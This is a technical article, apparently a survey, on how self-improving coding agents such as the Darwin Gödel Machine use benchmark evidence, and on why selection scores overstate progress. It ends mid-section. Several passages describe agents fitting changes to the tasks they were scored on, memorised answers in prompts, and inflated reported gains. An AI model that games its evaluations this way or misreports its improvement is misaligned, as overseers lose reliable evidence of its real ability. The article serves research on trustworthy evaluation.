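# Separating candidate generation from selection evidence in self-improving coding agents

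## How does a coding agent improve itself, and what evidence does each step use?

A self-improving coding agent is a program that writes and repairs software, and that also rewrites parts of its own source code to do this better. Several research groups have built such agents around large language models since 2025, and most of these agents repeat the same cycle. The agent attempts a set of programming tasks, a language model reads the record of a failure and suggests a change, the agent edits its own code, and the new version attempts tasks. The new version's score then affects whether later versions will build on it. The cycle uses tasks both to generate ideas for changes and to measure whether the changes worked, and the best-known systems use the same tasks for both.

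### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network that receives text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The code around it gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results to it. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer of prompts, tools, memory and control flow a harness, and the model and harness together make up an agent.

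A harness can be small. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which much later work builds on, started from an agent with a single prompt and two tools. One tool ran shell commands. The other displayed files and could edit a file only by overwriting all of it.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\Sigma$ is the harness. Training a model changes $\theta$. DGM and related systems keep $\theta$ fixed and rewrite $\Sigma$, which is an ordinary code repository, so a coding agent can already edit it.

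*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), counts a change as self-improvement only if it is made to the agent itself, persists, and helps in later work. Fixing a bug in someone else's project therefore does not count. In one example of self-improvement, an edit behind DGM's best agent added code that inspects the agent's finished patch. If the patch is empty or touches only test files, the code resets the repository and has the agent try again, up to three attempts in all. This rule doesn't refer to any particular project, but it suits a benchmark in which every task requires a change to the main source code, and it would presumably get in the way of a user who had asked only for new tests.

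A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that are graded automatically. In SWE-bench, the benchmark most used in this research, each task consists of a real open-source repository and a GitHub issue filed against it. The agent makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, and produces a patch. The patch is then graded with unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. *SWE-bench* (2023) requires the patch to make certain failing tests pass without breaking certain others that passed before, and a task counts as unsolved if even one of these tests is missing or fails. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. DGM used SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that 93 developers hired by OpenAI had screened to exclude tasks with unfair tests.

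Passing the tests is good evidence that a patch repairs the issue, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated further tests for patches that had passed and found that, on average, 29.6% of them behaved differently from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that SWE-bench Verified had become increasingly contaminated and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

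### From proof to measurement

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specified a theoretical machine that would do so only on proof of benefit. It contains a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher, which works through pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof about that rewrite. The searcher starts from axioms describing the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever is known of the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

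$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, and $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now yields higher utility than keeping its current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the proof also establishes that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber therefore calls the resulting changes globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

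The Gödel machine must skip any improvement it cannot prove, whether because it lacks the axioms or the computing time. This rules out practically every improvement to an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which seems clearly useful but may confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the model was trained. Nobody can derive the tool's effect from axioms, so DGM drops the proof and runs each new version on a benchmark.

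Replacing proofs with benchmark scores makes self-improvement practical, but it also changes the evidence behind each accepted change. The Gödel machine's theorem covers the machine's whole expected future, while a benchmark score covers only a finite list of tasks. The score is evidence about other tasks only to the extent that the listed tasks resemble them and the change was not made with the list in view. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding, and that better coding should mean better self-modification because editing one's own harness is a coding task.

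### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

DGM keeps an archive, a stored collection of earlier versions of the agent, which at the start holds only the initial one. Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from this archive. An agent with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ (between 0 and 1) and $n_i$ children that can still edit code receives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

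and the system draws parents at random in proportion to their weights, leaving out any agent with a perfect score. Suppose that the archive holds three agents. One scores 50% and has no children, another scores 50% and has four, and the third scores 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.047, so the chances of selection are roughly 77%, 15% and 7%. Good scores attract further work, crowded branches lose some of their pull, and weak agents keep a small chance of becoming parents.

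The system next diagnoses a failure by giving a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed, along with the parent's source code, the GitHub issue and the parent's patch. The prompt also includes the benchmark's private tests for that task and their results, which the agent never sees while solving it. o1 summarises what went wrong, lists possible improvements, picks one, and writes it up as a GitHub issue. The system instructs o1 to propose an improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not one specific to a single issue or repository.

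The parent then receives this write-up as a programming task, with its own code as the repository. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit the harness, and the edited copy is the child.

Scoring happens in stages because running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The child first attempts 10 tasks, to check whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140, for a total of 200. The task lists are fixed, with the first 10 all from the web framework Django and the next 50 split evenly between Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

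Finally the system stores the child. Many self-improving agents keep an incumbent, the current version, and replace it only when a candidate does better under some acceptance rule. DGM has no such contest. Any child that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent, because a later edit may turn a poor version into a good one. Scores do their work afterwards, through the choice of parents. (The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive lie outside the code that the agent may edit.)

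After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 50.0% on the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the initial and best agents on all of Polyglot, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. These scores reflect the models of 2024 and early 2025. When Ren and colleagues ran DGM in 2026 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it started at 60.0% and reached 86.7%.

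Both the self-modification and the archive seem to contribute. The SWE-bench result fell to 39.0% when the initial agent made all the edits, and to 23.0% when there was no archive and each edit built on the latest working version. These comparisons also use scores on the tasks that guided each search.

### Where the evidence enters

A Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) run uses benchmark results to diagnose problems in an agent, screen out broken child agents, weight the choice of parents, identify the best agent at the end, and report its performance. In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, every evaluation uses a single benchmark suite, $B$, which is supplied as input.

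The same task can both prompt an edit and help score it. When a parent fails a task, o1 reads that task's private tests, the parent makes a change in response, and the child is usually scored on the same task. With 60 tasks, each is worth 1.7 percentage points, so ten successive edits that each fixed only the task that prompted them would raise the score by almost 17 points.

There is no sign that DGM's gains came from solutions written to fit particular private tests. Zhang and colleagues found none when they read through logs and edits by hand, and they report that the evolved agents also did better on a benchmark that was not used in their evolution. Manual reading is good at finding hard-coded answers, but it is less suited to finding a retry rule or search habit that happens to fit the benchmark's tasks better than the work a programmer would give the agent.

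The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is a simpler loop of the same kind. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let one agent play every part. At each step the best agent so far reads through the archive and its benchmark results, decides on an improvement, and writes the next version, which then runs on the same benchmarks. "Best" refers to a utility that combines accuracy, cost and speed:

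$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300\,\text{s}}\right)\right)$$

An attempt that runs out of time earns half of this score. On a fixed random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, accuracy started at 17% and rose unevenly over 15 iterations. It was 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13, 53% at iteration 14 and 51% at the end. The headline figure of 53% is the highest of 16 measurements on the same 50 tasks, and the agent had access to the results of those tasks throughout the run.

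Later designs make fuller use of the shared evidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems base each edit on one agent's attempt at one task, typically a recent failure. Their system can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at one task. These comparisons need no extra task evaluations because they use records from the evaluations already run for scoring. The system also steers future scoring towards tasks that some agent has already failed, because those are more informative. *Hyperagents* (2026), an extension of DGM, makes the procedure that writes the edits editable as well. Sharing evidence is attractive mainly because rollouts take a lot of compute, and the same record can both score an agent and explain its failures.

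### Proposal, selection and test tasks

As is standard in machine learning, the tasks in a self-improvement loop can be divided by purpose into three groups, which papers usually call training, validation and test sets. The proposer is the model or agent that works out changes to the coding agent, and proposal tasks are those whose results and traces it may read. Selection tasks are those whose scores decide which candidate survives. Test tasks are used only to measure the final agent. In a separated loop, no task belongs to more than one group. Leakage is any route by which information about the selection tasks reaches the proposer, and in DGM and SICA this happens as a normal part of the loop.

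Wang and colleagues built a loop with this division. Unlike DGM, their system has an optimizer model that edits the harness of another agent, the executor, though it may also revise its own. They drew 110 tasks for proposals and 50 for selection from a pool of 593 GitHub-issue tasks, and tested on the 108 gradable tasks from a later monthly release. The optimizer reads full records of the executor's attempts at the proposal tasks and can try draft edits on those tasks. It never sees the content of the selection tasks or any attempt at them, but it receives a short summary of how its edits performed on them. The loop chooses the final harness from among the rounds by accuracy on the selection tasks.

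| Use of evidence | Shared loop (DGM) | Separated loop |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a failure | Log, private tests and results of a failed benchmark task | Logs and results of proposal tasks |
| Screening out broken candidates | First 10 tasks of the benchmark | Proposal tasks, or a check that the code runs |
| Choosing which version to build on | Scores on the benchmark | Scores on selection tasks |
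| Choosing the final agent | Scores on the benchmark | Scores on selection tasks |
| Reporting the result | Scores on the benchmark | Scores on test tasks |

Self-improving agents often use the same evidence for more than one step. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for guiding its search with test signals from the same benchmarks it uses to report results. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that using related cases to build updates, select candidates and report performance can make adaptation to an evaluator look like general progress.

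Holding back a set of test tasks answers only part of this criticism. It lets researchers discover that an agent's gains were specific to the benchmark, but only after the loop has used its whole budget favouring such gains. Separating proposal tasks from selection tasks helps earlier, because a change that only fixes the failure that prompted it does not raise the agent's score on the tasks used to decide what to keep.

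Using different models to propose and judge changes does not by itself separate the evidence used in each step. In DGM, o1 diagnoses failures, Claude edits the agent and unit tests score the result, but all three steps use the same pool of tasks. Replacing o1 with another company's model would not change that overlap. A loop with only one model could keep the evidence separate if the agent read its failures on one group of tasks, rewrote itself, and then faced unit tests on a group it had never seen.

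A second model may reason better or notice what the proposer overlooked, but rereading the same records yields no new facts. *VERSE*, by Wang and colleagues, proves a version of this for diagnosis. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, with prior probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and each needs its own repair. Let $\beta$ measure how similarly the two causes account for the recorded evidence, from 0 if the evidence identifies the cause to 1 if it is equally likely under either. Then no amount of re-analysis can bring the chance of picking the wrong repair below $\lambda(1-\lambda)\beta^2$. With even odds and $\beta = 0.8$, that is 0.25 × 0.64, so at least 16% of repairs will be wrong, however many models read the log. Running the agent again can lower this bound if the result depends on the true cause.

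## Why does the score used for selection overstate progress?

An agent selected by a self-improvement loop usually scores higher on the tasks used to select it than on new ones. Its inflation is its score on the selection tasks minus its score on test tasks. Inflation has two causes, luck and fitting. Every score is partly chance, so a loop that keeps the highest of several scores tends to keep one that chance has raised. Fitting occurs when a proposer that has read the selection tasks writes changes that help more on those tasks than on others. Hiding the selection tasks from the proposer prevents fitting, but luck alone can still produce inflation of 10 points or more.

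### The best of eighty equal agents

Suppose that a loop has produced 80 candidates, as a run of DGM might, and that each of them would solve 30% of all tasks of the relevant kind. None is better than any other. Each candidate attempts 50 selection tasks, which gives its score a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. About two thirds of the candidates will score within 6.5 points of 30%, but the loop keeps the highest scorer. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best score should be around 46%. The agent that earned it will still solve 30% of new tasks, which makes its inflation 16 points.

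Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Adding tasks reduces the inflation more than removing candidates does. Using 500 tasks instead of 50 lowers the expected inflation to 5 points, while using 8 candidates instead of 80 lowers it only to 9.

The example treats the 80 errors as independent, but in a real loop every candidate usually attempts the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of noise in a score, the choice of benchmark tasks and the variation in a model's answers to the same task. If the 50 tasks are easier than average, all 80 scores rise together and no candidate gains an advantage. Only errors that differ between candidates contribute to the winner's curse. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the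 winner's expected lead shrinks from 16 points to about $16\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the difference between two models' results on the same questions has about the same variance as one model's results. If the two scores are equally noisy, then $\rho \approx 0.5$, which lowers the expected best score in the example to 41%.

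Successive versions of one agent are more alike than two arbitrary models, but even identical copies would get different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. On a random 50 of those tasks, the standard deviation would be nearly 5 points, so the best of 80 unchanged copies would still score about 11 points too high.

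Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes its output repeatable, did not remove this variation. Two runs on a Django task produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Averaging several rollouts per task would reduce this part of the noise but would take proportionally more compute.

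Luck on this scale is too small to explain the largest gains that self-improving agents have shown, but it could account for many of the individual gains from one version to the next. If all 16 versions of the Self-Improving Coding Agent had been equally good, luck would have raised the best score by roughly 9 points, whereas the actual rise was 36.

### Changes that fit the tasks the proposer has read

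The crudest kind of fitting is an edit that checks for a particular task. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites coding agents' harnesses and filters out such edits. It rejects any edit that names a task, a test function or a private symbol from the code under evaluation, and any branch that triggers on words found only in particular tasks. Other cases are harder to filter. *TransHarness* (2026) points out that a correction can be specific to its source task even when the underlying failure is common. For example, an agent might often forget to run a project's tests, and a proposer might respond with a rule that works only for Django's test command.

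When an agent does worse on new tasks, we can't tell from the drop alone whether luck or fitting caused it. Wang and colleagues, in their critique of harness evolution, found that gains on terminal tasks vanished once the search and test tasks were disjoint. They attributed this to task-specific shortcuts, but luck could also have contributed, because their loop chose its final harness on only ten validation tasks.

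Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tried to tell the two causes apart. Their agent does not write code; it searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. They changed only its prompts, using GEPA, an optimizer that has a language model read records of an agent's attempts and rewrite its prompts, then keeps the rewrites that score well on a validation set. The study used 24 training, 24 validation and 500 test questions, with no topics shared between groups. The winning prompts raised the agent's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.202 on the validation questions and 0.079 on the test questions.

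Nearly half of the words in the winning prompts were memorised answers to training questions, an apparent sign of fitting, but these answers earned no reward even on those questions. They could hardly have raised the validation score either, since the validation questions were about other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.202 and 0.079 to choosing among seven candidates on 24 questions with a noisy judge.

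Both causes could have affected the experiments in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), another study of prompt optimization, because the validation examples also supplied the feedback. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples. Wholesale copying is unlikely to explain the difference, since 16 of the study's 19 final prompts contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark. Luck and rules that fit the examples without quoting them both remain possible explanations.

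### How large the winner's curse should be

Luck has a size that statistics can predict. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, do this for a loop that keeps one incumbent. In each generation a proposer writes $K$ candidates, and the loop scores them on the same $n$ selection items as the incumbent. The measured gain of candidate $k$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r_k(x_i) - r_0(x_i)\right]$$

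where $r_k(x_i)$ is 1 if the candidate answers item $x_i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and $r_0(x_i)$ is the same for the incumbent. Under the greedy acceptance rule, the candidate with the highest measured gain replaces the incumbent if that gain is above zero.

The true gain, $\Delta_k$, is the difference in accuracy over all items of this kind. Hu and Tang model the measured gain as the true gain plus two errors:

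$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

The shared error $c$ is the same for every candidate in a generation because the loop compares them all with one incumbent on one set of items. If the incumbent's score was lucky, $c$ is negative and every candidate looks worse than it is. The individual error $\eta_k$ is specific to candidate $k$. True gains are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Both kinds of error are normally distributed with mean 0, with standard deviation $e_c$ for the shared error and $e_\eta$ for the individual errors.

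The overstatement follows in three steps. The shared error shifts all the candidates equally, so it has no effect on which of them wins. Around their own average, the measured gains then have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w = \sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$, which combines real differences with individual luck. The best of $K$ candidates should therefore stand $\sigma_w\kappa_K$ above the average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.4 for 80). Finally, only a fraction $h_w^2 = s^2/\sigma_w^2$ of this lead reflects real differences. The rest is luck:

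$$E\left[\hat{\Delta}_{\hat{k}} - \Delta_{\hat{k}}\right] = (1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K + E[c]$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the candidate with the highest measured gain, and $E$ is the average over many repetitions. On a fresh set of items, $E[c]$ is zero. If the candidates are all equally good, $s = 0$ and the formula reduces to $e_\eta\kappa_K$, the calculation in the example of eighty agents. Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

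Plausible values for the instruction-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang ran are $K = 4$, $s = 7$ points and an individual error variance of 0.075 per item. With 16 items, $e_\eta$ is 6.8 points and the winner's gain is overstated by about 5 points. With 256 items, $e_\eta$ is 1.7 points and the gain is overstated by 0.4 points.

The formula describes the best candidate in a generation, whether or not it replaces the incumbent. The bias is larger among accepted changes, because a harmful change is accepted only when its measurement error is large and positive. Suppose a candidate lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The measurement is right on average, but the loop accepts the candidate only if the error exceeds 5 points. This happens 16% of the time, and the average error in those cases is 1.53 standard errors, or 7.6 points. The loop therefore records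 an average gain of 2.6 points for a change that lowers accuracy by 5. Accepting only changes that appear to help adds the most bias when most proposals are harmful.

### What happened in the October 2026 experiments

Hu and Tang tested the model on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the language model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it had answered wrongly, and it wrote four new instructions. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 categories (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The starting instruction was one sentence, such as "Classify the question."

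In initial exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out test items as well as on the selection items. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC at least 75% of first rewrites did. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average later rewrite lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger proposer changed these figures little.

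Hu and Tang pre-registered the main experiment, writing down its design and hypotheses before the first run. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight random seeds for each condition. The wrongly answered questions came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the proposer never read a selection item and could not write changes to fit one. Each loop reused its selection items for 20 generations. The table shows the greedy loops' final results, in percentage points, with 16, 64 and 256 selection items.

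| Model and task | Inflation (16 / 64 / 256 items) | Gain on test items (16 / 64 / 256 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

In the loops with only 16 selection items, inflation ranged from 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. Loops with 256 items kept it between 1 and 5. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while test accuracy fell slightly. The reduction in inflation with more items was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Because these loops already separated proposal tasks from selection tasks, the results are strong evidence that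 this separation does not make the selection score trustworthy.

A bigger selection set did not always produce a better final instruction. It increased test gains on TREC by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger, but did not increase them on GSM8K. This is probably because GSM8K left little room for improvement, since no condition there gained more than 3.1 points. Stricter acceptance rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

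Most coding agents that improve themselves start from a harness that already works, which is harder to improve than a one-sentence instruction. Hu and Tang imitated this by restarting the loop from the final instruction of an earlier run, this time with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Over eight seeds with 16 selection items, the average reported gain was 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while test accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and test accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0.

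Hu and Tang tested the formula against the first-generation replacements in the pre-registered runs, using estimates of $\mu$ and $s$ from the earlier runs and allowing for acceptance. With 16 items the gains were 9.1 points too high on average, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 items the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. Although the averages were close, the predictions were far off in some individual settings, such as Banking77, where the gain was 12.9 points too high against a predicted 7.0. The formula can therefore indicate the typical size of the error but cannot correct the score of a particular run.

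### Small selection sets and extra search

Hu and Tang also ran two established prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, and varied the number of validation items the optimizers used for selection. They stopped GEPA after 1,000 single-item evaluations. With 16 validation items, its reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the reported gain was 6.2 points, although the program had become 0.9 points worse. With 256 validation items, reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

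The final programs were nonetheless about equally good. Scoring a candidate on 16 items takes few evaluations, so the small set let GEPA make about ten times as many rewriting attempts within the same budget. In longer runs of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA accumulated 91 programs with 16 validation items and 9 with 256. The real gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively, but the small set overstated its gain by 26.5 points.

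MIPROv2 gave the opposite result on TREC. It writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and then searches among them, so a smaller validation set does not let it generate more instructions. Its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set gave the better result in all five pairs of runs. On Banking77, the 16-item runs returned programs 1.6 points worse than the starting one, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. The larger set's advantage on TREC took sixteen times as many evaluations.

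Hu and Tang tested loops that changed short instructions, with a fixed rule grading each answer. They did not test coding agents or other multi-step agents. The statistics of choosing a maximum apply to any noisy score, but the share of harmful proposals and the spread of true gains could be quite different when a strong coding model edits its own harness. Rollouts also add noise that a single short answer mostly lacks, and where this noise is specific to each candidate, the formula predicts a larger winner's curse.

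### How a lucky incumbent becomes hard to replace

Reusing the selection items also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. An incumbent that was selected partly by luck has a positive error on these items, and that error lowers the measured gain of every later candidate.

Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% answered 12 of 16 selection items correctly, for a score of 75%. A challenger with a true accuracy of 65% is better, but because of the incumbent's lucky score, it needs 13 correct answers to take over. The chance of that is only about 13% if the challenger's luck is independent of the incumbent's.

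The pre-registered runs show signs of this. With 16 items, when a candidate replaced an incumbent that the loop had selected, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, well below the 9.7 points that the model predicts for fresh items. The errors still accumulate because each replacement adds its overstatement to the existing inflation. With 16 items, inflation beyond the starting instruction's offset averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points after the tenth.

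Lock-in can block real improvements, but it can also protect the incumbent from harmful rewrites, and most rewrites were harmful. In the exploratory runs, about 16% of the candidates in generations 11 to 20 scored higher than their incumbent on the test items, while fewer than 2% did so on the selection items. But most of the gains on the test items were too small to distinguish from noise, and only 2.3% of candidates gained more than 1.8 points.

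One small experiment drew fresh selection items in every generation, which removes lock-in. The loop replaced its incumbent twice as often as with fixed items, but its test gain was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. This is only weak evidence that lock-in does more good than harm, because the experiment used a single task and three runs per condition.

DGM has no incumbent, but luck can similarly distort its choice of parents. An agent whose true score is 40% but which scores 50% by luck gets a selection weight of 0.50 instead of 0.27, before DGM adjusts for how many children it has. It is therefore chosen as a parent nearly twice as often as it should be.

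### Estimating the real gain

The direct remedy is to score the starting and final versions on tasks the loop has never used. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 unused items, which requires 128 extra evaluations, equal to a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 selection items. The gains reported by such loops were 10.8 points too high on average, and the 64-item check removed this bias. The root-mean-square error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

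An error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average real gain in those loops (6.2 points). By Wang's rule of thumb, the uncertainty would be similar, about 6 points, for a coding agent that solves half of its tasks. Detecting gains of a few points takes a few hundred items. For coding agents, even the small check of 128 rollouts would cost roughly $750 at DGM's cost per task. Scores on the unused tasks also stay unbiased only while they have no influence on the loop.

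A loop can instead correct its report without further evaluations by multiplying each winner's lead by $h_w^2$, the fraction of the lead that is probably real. In Hu and Tang's data, this removed most of the average bias with 16 items but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings. Shrinkage corrects for each candidate's luck, but not for an error that all the candidates share.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for reporting results after the search has ended. SIREN freezes the shortlist of candidates and randomly splits a new pool of evaluation items in half ten times. In each split, one half sets each candidate's weight and the other half measures the weighted result. The average over the splits estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing will do on new items, and resampling provides the confidence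 interval.

SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with eleven open-weight models and two prompt-tuning methods. The winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. In the 44 comparisons on mathematics with random search, the winner's score led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 23 cases, compared with two for SIREN.

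These figures are somewhat biased in SIREN's favor because the reference value assumes SIREN's own weighting. Under that weighting, a candidate scoring 10 points higher receives only about 11% more weight, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average. A developer who deploys the single best candidate may actually do better than that. Part of the gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore a difference in what the two methods measure, as the paper acknowledges.

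### Gains in a model that has not changed

The winner's curse can also appear when evaluating only one version, if the analysis selects individual problems by their results. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies self-training, which updates a language model's parameters using its own answers. Researchers often ask whether such training lets a model solve problems it previously could not. A common test counts the problems that the original model failed in all $k$ attempts and the trained model solved at least once.

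Xu and colleagues applied this test to Qwen3-8B without training it between evaluations. They evaluated the model twice on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with 128 attempts per problem each time. It never solved 25 of the problems in the first evaluation, but solved 7 of those 25 in the second, each in only one of the 128 attempts. By this test, the unchanged model had an "expansion" rate of 28%. Some problems that the model can solve very occasionally will go unsolved in the first evaluation by chance, and their scores can only stay at zero or rise in the second.

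Requiring two successes brought the false rate in that comparison to zero, but the rate was 5.8% over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model. Xu and colleagues concluded that the false rate itself has to be measured repeatedly. Their replacement test pools eleven evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and tests each problem statistically against that baseline. It produced no false detections in eleven checks. On the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11, while self-training improved results on at most 2.

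Coding agents are at risk of phantom gains of this kind because their self-improvement loops select failed tasks. The agent that averaged 34.4% in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs would solve 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five, so its results vary between attempts on more than a third of the benchmark. If a loop diagnoses a failure on one of these tasks and edits the harness, the next version may pass even though the edit did nothing. A frozen control would expose this by rerunning the unchanged agent on the same failed tasks and counting only the new version's improvement beyond that result.

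A frozen control measures noise in the evaluation but not variation between runs of the loop. In Xu and colleagues' study, one self-training method changed accuracy on AIME by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found similar instability in agents that improve by storing written notes from earlier tasks. Shuffling the task order turned an expected improvement of 1.5% into a decline of 4.5%. Even an accurately measured gain from one run is therefore weak evidence of what the same method would achieve in another run.

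## How can a system keep proposal feedback and selection tasks apart?

Systems usually keep the two kinds of evidence apart by dividing the tasks before the search begins and letting the proposer read only some of them. Most use one fixed split. Two other designs waste fewer tasks: cross-fitting, which uses each of two groups of tasks to test proposals developed on the other, and a continuing supply of new tasks. Any of these designs can fail if closely related tasks are on both sides of the split.

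### The separated loop

A loop with a fixed split works as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into proposal, selection and test groups, keeping related tasks in the same group.
2. Run the incumbent on the proposal tasks and give the proposer the full records, including the grading results.
3. Let the proposer write a candidate. It may try out drafts on the proposal tasks as often as its budget allows.
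4. Freeze the candidate's code.
5. Run the frozen candidate on the selection tasks and apply the acceptance rule.
6. Return a limited result to the proposer, such as the decision or the overall score.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the budget runs out. Then freeze the final agent and run it on the test tasks, whose results never go back into the loop.

Freezing ties each score to one version of the code. If the proposer could keep editing while the selection tasks were running, it could respond to what happened in them, and the score would mix results from different versions. Version-control software such as Git makes freezing easy because every saved version has its own identifier, which the evaluator can use to fetch it.

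Step 6 deliberately leaks information about the selection tasks to the proposer, even if it returns only a yes or no. This information builds up over many rounds.

Opening the test tasks once means making no further decisions after seeing their results, however many rollouts are run. A developer who sees a disappointing test score, adjusts the loop and starts again has turned the test tasks into selection tasks.

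### How VERSE divides its tasks

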